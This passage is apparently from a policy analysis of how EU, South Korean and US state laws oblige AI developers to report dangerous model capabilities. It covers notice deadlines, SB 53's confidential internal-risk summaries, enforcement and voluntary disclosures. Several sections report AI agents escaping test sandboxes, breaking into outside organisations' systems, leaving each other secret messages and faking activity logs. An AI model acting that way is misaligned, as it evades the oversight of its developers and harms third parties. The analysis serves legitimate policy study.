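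The model report covers a single model. It contains the evaluation results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Of the documents the AI Office receives, this is the one in which a dangerous capability should appear. The report is due by the time the company releases the model in the EU. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies a shorter interim version straight away.

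The timetable below extends the earlier example to a developer that has signed the Code and is preparing its first framework. The developer completes each step as late as the rules allow, but does not use the optional delay to the model report.

| Date | What happens | What the AI Office gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer estimates 3.6 × 10^25 operations | Nothing yet |
| 15 March | Two weeks end | The compute estimate and method |
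| 1 April | Training starts | Nothing new |
| 12 April | Four weeks after the notice | The framework, within five business days |
| 28 April | Training passes 10^25 operations | Nothing new |
| 9 July | Training ends | Nothing new |
| 20 July | Tests show a dangerous biological capability | Nothing new |
| 1 September | Release in the EU | The model report |

In this example, the Commission knows about the model four months before the tests but learns of the dangerous capability six weeks after the developer does, on the day customers can start using the model. The AI Office encourages informal contact during training, and a careful company might well contact the office in July. Neither Article 52 nor the Code sets a reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers the capability. The Code does set such deadlines for incidents: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure,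 five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

After a model's release, the Code comes closer to a duty triggered by discovery. Under the same rule that can bring a near miss to the regulator, a signatory must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. It must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of finalising it. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If users found a way to get help with weapons from the model that the original tests had missed, the company would have to revise its report even if nobody had been harmed. The rule's weakness is that the company itself judges whether its old justification still holds.

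### Dangerous models below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and its tests show that the model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. Whether the company has to notify the Commission depends on how one reads Article 52.

The AI Act's notification duty arguably covers models with high-impact capabilities even if they fall below the threshold of 10^25 operations. The duty applies to any model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. Passing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission's summary of Article 52, which has no legal force, refers to models that meet "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities", which suggests that either is enough.

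Two footnotes in the guidelines give a narrower reading. Until the Commission adopts further rules, a company must notify only if it passes 10^25 operations or modifies a model with high-impact capabilities by more than the one-third limit. The company in the example has done neither, so on this reading it need not notify. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so the company would face little risk of enforcement if it did not notify.

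Even under the broader reading, the company might not have to notify. The duty would apply only if its model matched the most advanced ones, and strong performance in biology alone might not be enough.

The narrow reading also fits oddly with the guidelines, under which a model has systemic risk as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. Its provider must then meet the requirements of Article 55. The provider of a small model that matched the most capable ones would therefore have to test it and reduce its risks, but would not have to tell the Commission that it existed.

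Distillation makes such models easier to produce. Suppose a developer uses a 400-billion-parameter model to write 1 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including that text. Training the smaller model takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations and writing the text takes about 8 × 10^23. The total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. The compute used to train the larger model does not count, even if the smaller model learnt much of its biology from the larger one's text.

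The Act handles all these cases through designation. *Recital 113* of the preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, relies on the scientific panel's alerts and the AI Office's own monitoring to find models that the Commission did not know about. Neither can easily detect an unpublished test result. An employee could report the result through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, or the Commission could ask the company, but it would need a reason to ask.

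The Commission could close much of the gap without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary, and the Commission says new benchmarks could become new triggers for notice. Its website describes the threshold as "currently under review", though the figure was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026. If the review only raised the threshold, fewer companies would have to notify and dangerous small models would be no more visible.

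### Enforcement since August 2026

A company that failed to notify risked no fine in the first year, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or recall it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

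The evaluation unit that uses these powers has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit that small can read companies' reports, but it would struggle to search for undeclared models on its own.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

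Two incidents were the first serious test of these powers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed a similar case, in which a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model guessed credentials that it treated as allowed under the test.

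OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

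Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to formally investigate both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has officially said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on these incidents at all, because they happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces on its *Article 52* page, also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

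The people who described the Commission's plans to Bloomberg gave the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The guidelines partly support this. They say a model's life begins when its main training run starts, and they require providers to assess its risks continuously from then on. They also treat later versions by the same developer as the same model. If a version that misbehaved in a test came from the same training run as one already on sale, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market when the test took place.

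The two-week notice is further evidence that the Act applies during development, since it can be due before training begins. Such an early duty would make little sense if the exemption covered everything before release. Lawyers on the other side can reply that the preamble bases this notice on the developer's ability to plan its compute, and that a duty to announce a future product does not bring every experiment on that product under the Act. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The companies meant to run closed tests, though, and it is unclear whether an accidental escape turns a closed test into a real-world one.

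The outcome of this dispute will affect capability reporting more than the size of any fine. If the exemption applies, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model has no enforceable duty to tell the Commission until it brings the model to market, which it might never do. The guidelines treat internal use as a market release only if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A company in California that used a very capable model purely for its own research could keep it outside the European system indefinitely.

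### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A presidential decree sets this figure and adds conditions concerning the system's technology and level of risk. A developer that trained a model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would therefore have to notify the EU but not South Korea. Operators of covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies with no office in the country must appoint a local representative to handle the submission.

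Under the Korean duty, a company must report how it manages risk, rather than estimate compute as the European notice requires. That report may reveal a dangerous capability if the company's own assessment found one, but the Korean law sets no deadline equivalent to the EU's two weeks and leaves the details of submission to the ministry. The penalties are also much lighter. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and a company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

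## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires companies to submit confidential summaries of risk from their internal use of powerful models. The duty applies even to models that a company never releases to customers, a case that European law may miss. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

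SB 53 was California's second attempt at such a law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and pre-release assessments of whether a model could cause critical harm, and would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Governor Newsom vetoed it, then commissioned the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. SB 53 follows that group's advice to rely mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

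### Who is covered

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is the same as in the 2023 executive order and ten times the EU's. Operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards the total, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

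Most of the duties fall only on the large developers. A company with revenue of $300 million and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must report incidents and, at release, publish basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. It does not have to disclose its risk assessments to anyone. A company with revenue of $2 billion whose biggest model took 5 × 10^25 operations has no reporting duties under the law, even if it discovers a dangerous capability in testing.

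The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations criticized the revenue test, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too and giving the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Their letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the bill's hearing on 11 September 2025. The legislature partly accepted the argument, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or less advanced models, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law.

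California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The committee expected that the department could propose criteria based on capabilities. But the department can only advise, so the compute threshold stays until the legislature amends it.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

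- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion works as a rough test of uplift. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and declines in a company's share price.

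The wording on cyberattacks, unlike that of the 2023 order, covers only models that attack without human oversight. A criminal gang that directs a model step by step is providing that oversight, so a developer whose tests showed that its model made skilled hackers far more effective could conclude that the finding was outside the definition, unless the model could also do the work unsupervised.

### Four kinds of disclosure

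SB 53 creates three disclosures that developers owe without any incident, and a separate duty to report incidents.

| Disclosure | Who owes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; only large ones include risk assessments | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
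| Summary of risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

The framework describes how the company defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risk from internal use. The state prescribes only the topics the framework must cover. But the company must comply with whatever it publishes, so a promise to test each model for biological capabilities becomes enforceable.

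Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results, in their transparency reports, so the public should learn of a dangerous capability there. Developers may redact the reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a finding about pathogens is an obvious candidate for redaction. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law does not require them to send it to the state, so California officials may see only the redacted version.

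### The summary of internal risk

The confidential summary is the law's clearest duty triggered by a model's capabilities. It is due on a schedule and covers models that the company has not released and may never release. The transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to others, and the incident report only after an incident.

The committee said the legislature added it because the most serious risks may emerge well before release, so a public report made at release would come too late. The committee cited the expert group's warning that a sufficiently capable system might learn to deceive its developer and get around its safety controls. A company that uses such a model to write its code or run its experiments faces that danger from the first day of use.

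The developer decides most of what the summary contains, because the law sets no format, requires no particular test, and asks only for a summary of the assessment. The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that made none would have nothing to summarise. The 2023 order left the same gap. California closes part of it by requiring the developer to explain in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use, and then to follow that framework, although the developer could still write a framework that commits it to little.

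A developer that files at the end of each quarter could report an assessment almost three months after finishing it. An assessment finished on 5 October, for example, would be reported on 31 December, 87 days later. A developer can also choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The law does not define how long a reasonable interval can be, and it does not require earlier reporting, even of an alarming discovery.

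A harder problem is that the summary covers risk "resulting from internal use", not what the model can do. If a company finds that its unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but only vetted employees use the model, it could reasonably judge that its staff are unlikely to make a weapon. Its summary could then rate the internal risk as low and hardly mention the capability. The duty suits dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model that sabotages research or escapes, but it is poorly suited to models that could help people make biological weapons, the example people most often give for early notice.

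SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A tester worried about the pathogen result could report it this way without waiting for the next summary. But the tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities already posed such a danger, which would be hard to conclude from one test.

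### What the legislature took out

Earlier versions of the bill came closer to requiring developers to report a dangerous capability in itself. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded their capability thresholds and to document what they did in response. The final law requires developers to describe their thresholds and to summarise the results of assessments when they release a model, but it does not expressly require them to announce that a model has crossed a threshold.

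The September amendments also merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk", which shifted the law's focus from what a model can do to the risk it creates. Testers can assess whether a model is able to do something dangerous. To decide whether that ability creates a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths, the company must also judge who would use the model, what they would do with it and how well its safeguards would work. Koessler and colleagues argued that risk is harder to measure than capability. The added judgments also give a company more room to reach an answer that suits it.

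Other changes weakened the checks on what companies report. The legislature dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). It raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered. It also removed whistleblower protections for contractors, including outside red-teamers and auditors, who may know a model's dangerous abilities as well as anyone. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

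The amendments also changed the duty on internal use. Companies would have had to publish their internal-use assessments under a previous draft, but now they would send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. This gives the public less information, but a company can be more candid in a document that rivals and attackers won't read. The business groups still objected, calling a three-month cycle unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the state.

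Anthropic supported the bill, including the confidential summaries. It argued in a letter to the committee that without a legal requirement, companies competing to build stronger models would be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

### What the state can do with a summary

The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries, incident reports and employees' reports are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request.

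California's Attorney General and the Office may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. An emergency agency that learned of a new biological capability from a summary would probably want advice from federal scientists, and the law does not make clear whether it may share the summary with them. This omission works against Kolt and colleagues' aim of getting reports to agencies that can act on them.

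From January 2027, the Office must also publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one about whistleblower reports. Neither report has to cover the summaries, so the public may never learn how many there were or what kinds of danger they described.

SB 53 gives the Office no power to demand the full assessment, order a test or delay a release. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to send a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or violates its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

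For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005 per cent of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be about 600 times as large. The state's resources are modest too. The state Justice Department estimated its costs at about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That estimate included work on incident reports that the final law assigns to the Office of Emergency Services.

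### The first year

Developers can submit incident reports and periodic summaries to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal, and members of the public can also use it to report incidents, according to the agency's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. There is no public count of the summaries received. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

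The published frameworks are easier to check. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had such safety policies before SB 53, which turned large developers' voluntary promises into obligations. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The dispute was about how to interpret the framework's wording, and such disputes are likely to be common when companies write the rules they must follow.

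The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains most of this. Loss of control of a model, or theft or alteration of its weights, counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and the attack apparently injured nobody. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once that risk has materialised, which implies harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

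The remaining provision covers models that deceive their developer, and it requires a materially increased catastrophic risk but no injury. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

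METR, a research group OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer's monitoring. On those facts, the incident was arguably reportable if it also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state's answer makes companies less likely to report the next borderline case.

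OpenAI's internal-use summaries might have covered the danger before the attack. But the law does not define internal use, and a company could argue that running a model in a test is evaluation, not use. If the state received a relevant summary, the public would not know, because the summaries are confidential.

Since then, California has learned what it knows largely through other powers. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The state sued on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI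 had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of and failed to follow its own internal policies.

The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint seeks court orders to stop the practices and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. That law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53 itself.

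Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they called for strengthening SB 53. For capability reporting, the simplest fix would be a deadline that starts when a company finds a serious capability, because adding more kinds of incident to the law would still delay reports until an incident happened.

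### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. According to Kodama and Chen, the two main differences are that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days and requires their published frameworks to be more detailed.

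The shorter deadline speeds up reports of events but not of test results. Kodama and Chen describe New York's law as otherwise quite similar to SB 53, which suggests the state will also depend on regular summaries for early warning about unreleased models.

New York's amended act adds an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. A financial regulator is used to examining companies that hold confidential information, but it has no obvious expertise in pathogens or software exploits. The amendments also lowered the maximum fines in the version that passed the legislature, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

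Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it with the California and New York laws as enacted legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi also counts Illinois among the states that used SB 53 as a model. Illinois officials would need something like California's confidential summary to get advance notice of a dangerous capability, because published frameworks describe how a company tests its models and incident reports describe what went wrong.

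The states benefit more from having similar laws than from having additional ones. A developer can send much the same documents to each state, which lowers the cost of compliance. But if all the states use the same high compute threshold and let companies choose the tests, a dangerous model that goes unreported in one state is likely to go unreported in the others.

### The free-speech objection

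A company could ask a court to strike down these duties as compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to silence people and companies or make them speak. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that forced pregnancy centres to display notices about state services. The Court treated the law as regulating speech based on its content, which a government can normally defend only by proving that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

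Courts apply a more lenient test to some commercial disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Opponents can argue that a catastrophic-risk assessment, unlike a list of ingredients, falls outside this category because it is a prediction about what other people might do with a model, and experts disagree about such predictions.

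Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, support the objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is more similar to SB 53. It required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and to give them to the Attorney General on request. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about potential harm. The state pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the court did not accept that this exempted the requirement from the First Amendment.

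California needs more than confidentiality to defend its internal-use summary. Its better argument is that SB 53 concerns weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, while the earlier laws concerned lawful speech. Those laws pressed companies to take positions on which posts or videos were harmful, and the court feared that the state was using them to censor content indirectly. A report that a model escaped its controls in testing is more like an engineer's report on a failing valve than an opinion about a video.

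Regulators also routinely make companies report facts to them. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to disclosing its holdings to the securities regulator, and noted that the regulator was the only audience. That decision does not bind the Ninth Circuit. It concerned facts about shareholdings, so it would help California most with the factual parts of a summary, such as which tests a company ran and what the model did.

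The objection is strongest against the first item in the definition of catastrophic risk, expert-level help with a weapon. Such help consists of information, so a company could argue that the state is forcing it to give opinions about the dangers of speech. California could answer that preventing mass deaths is as compelling an interest as any, and that requiring a short confidential summary of an assessment the company has already made is a narrow way to pursue it. I expect that answer to succeed more easily for the summary than for the public reports, since a court could ask why the public needs to read a company's predictions.

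xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already brought a related case against a different California law. AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about the data they use to train their models. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and destroys trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. In April 2026 it also challenged Colorado's AI Act on constitutional grounds, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, records. The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps the internal-use summaries out of public records.

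### The threat of federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state law, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025, Congress rejected a proposed ban on state AI regulation. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a later proposal that would have put preemption into the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

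In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The Commission would need authority from Congress, and it is doubtful that its powers over communications extend to risk reports about AI models. A new federal statute would be a firmer basis for preemption, and the pending FRONTIER Act contains a preemption clause.

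SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and California will treat it as complying. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that chose it.

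A company that follows a designated federal standard satisfies only the section of California's law on incident reports. It would still have to send the state summaries of internal risk, which a different section requires. Congress could preempt much more. A federal statute that required incident reports and displaced all state rules on frontier models would end the summaries without replacing them with any other notice of unreleased capabilities.

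## What developers have told governments without being obliged to

Since President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, the US government has relied mainly on developers to disclose voluntarily what their models can do. Some developers have promised in writing to report dangerous capabilities, and five have agreed to let a federal agency test their models. In 2026, Anthropic gave US officials advance notice of a model that was unusually good at hacking. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

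### Promises in company safety policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with published safety policies as of December 2025. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, so those developers already have a way of deciding that a model has become dangerous, which is the hardest part of designing a duty triggered by capabilities. But few companies have promised to tell a government when that happens.

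In a November 2025 survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute found promises to notify governments of dangerous capabilities at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and none at OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more protection than ASL-2, the second of its AI Safety Levels, which are increasingly strict sets of safeguards for more dangerous models. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed stricter safeguards once it reached a capability threshold, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training, like an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

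Google DeepMind's promise had more conditions. The company wrote that it would "aim to" share relevant information with the authorities if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and if sharing would help make frontier AI safer.

If Anthropic and Google DeepMind each found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and then added safeguards they considered sufficient, only Anthropic would have to notify the government, because its model needed those safeguards. Google DeepMind would no longer consider the risk unmitigated, so the government would hear nothing about a dangerous model protected only by safeguards that nobody outside the company had checked.

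Neither promise set a deadline or named an agency to notify. Notices under Anthropic's promise also become less informative as models improve. Once every new model needs more than ASL-2 protection, a notice that the latest one does too gives no information about its new capabilities.

A company can also disclose a capability without having promised to. OpenAI's policy has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", and a model reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. OpenAI said at the same time that it would soon release the model widely. A public announcement so close to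 release gives governments less time to prepare than a private notice right after the tests.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement to share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It covers flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute found the details of its use unclear. A company's competitors could learn of a dangerous capability through the agreement before any government did. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had contacts at government agencies and a 24-hour protocol for communicating about risks in areas such as biology and hacking. Z.ai could use these to notify the government, but they do not commit it to reporting any particular finding.

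These promises are given as they stood in late 2025, and a company can change or drop its own at any time. California's SB 53 makes this a little harder, because the state's Attorney General could enforce any promise to notify the government in a large developer's published framework for as long as it stayed there.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Commerce Department tests frontier models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, Commerce announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which the government renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI policy.

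The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after their public release and to carry out related research. Unlike officials under the 2023 order, CAISI's staff can look for dangers that the company overlooked, and they do not have to rely on the company's own results.

But government testing does not replace notice from the developer. CAISI learns about the abilities it tests for, while a company's researchers may discover others during months of daily use. An agreement built around public release also provides no obvious time to test a model the company intends to keep to itself. And because the agreements are voluntary, a company could withdraw without breaking a reporting law.

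CAISI's director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out four days into the job. Companies may be less willing to share information voluntarily with an agency whose leadership and purpose keep changing.

### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in a few weeks, many of them critical. ITPro's *Project Glasswing* describes two of them, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the line of code containing the second flaw five million times without catching it.

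Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could fix such flaws. The programme started with eleven outside partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase) and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic said the aim was to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic told Platformer that, before launching the programme, it had briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). They included officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect government networks and infrastructure such as power plants. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to change its contract to permit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and a judge had blocked the government's attempt to declare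 it a supply-chain risk. The company gave notice anyway, so voluntary reporting can continue despite bad relations with at least part of a government.

The briefing did not give CISA the means to act on what it had heard. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the agency had no access to Mythos, although more than 40 companies and other organisations did. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that other agencies were still negotiating for access after the announcement. CISA got full access only in June, about two months after the briefing, and even then the White House cyber office had not set clear rules for using the model, an official told Defense One (2026). Also in June, President Trump ordered a formal scheme for early government access.

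Canadian bank executives and regulators met in April to discuss the risks from Mythos. The advance briefings that Anthropic described to Platformer were for US officials. Under a voluntary system, the company decides which other governments to brief.

CP24's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that some experts wondered whether Anthropic's warnings were a marketing ploy. Calling a product too powerful to release also advertises it. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, nevertheless said that people should take the matter seriously. Others could check much of Anthropic's evidence, because software makers can test whether a reported flaw is real. A claim that a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen is much harder to verify.

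The remedy, repairing the software, was also fairly clear, but it takes far longer than finding the flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies the new bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching the large numbers of flaws that such models can find. Early notice gave defenders more time, but they still had to do most of the work.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

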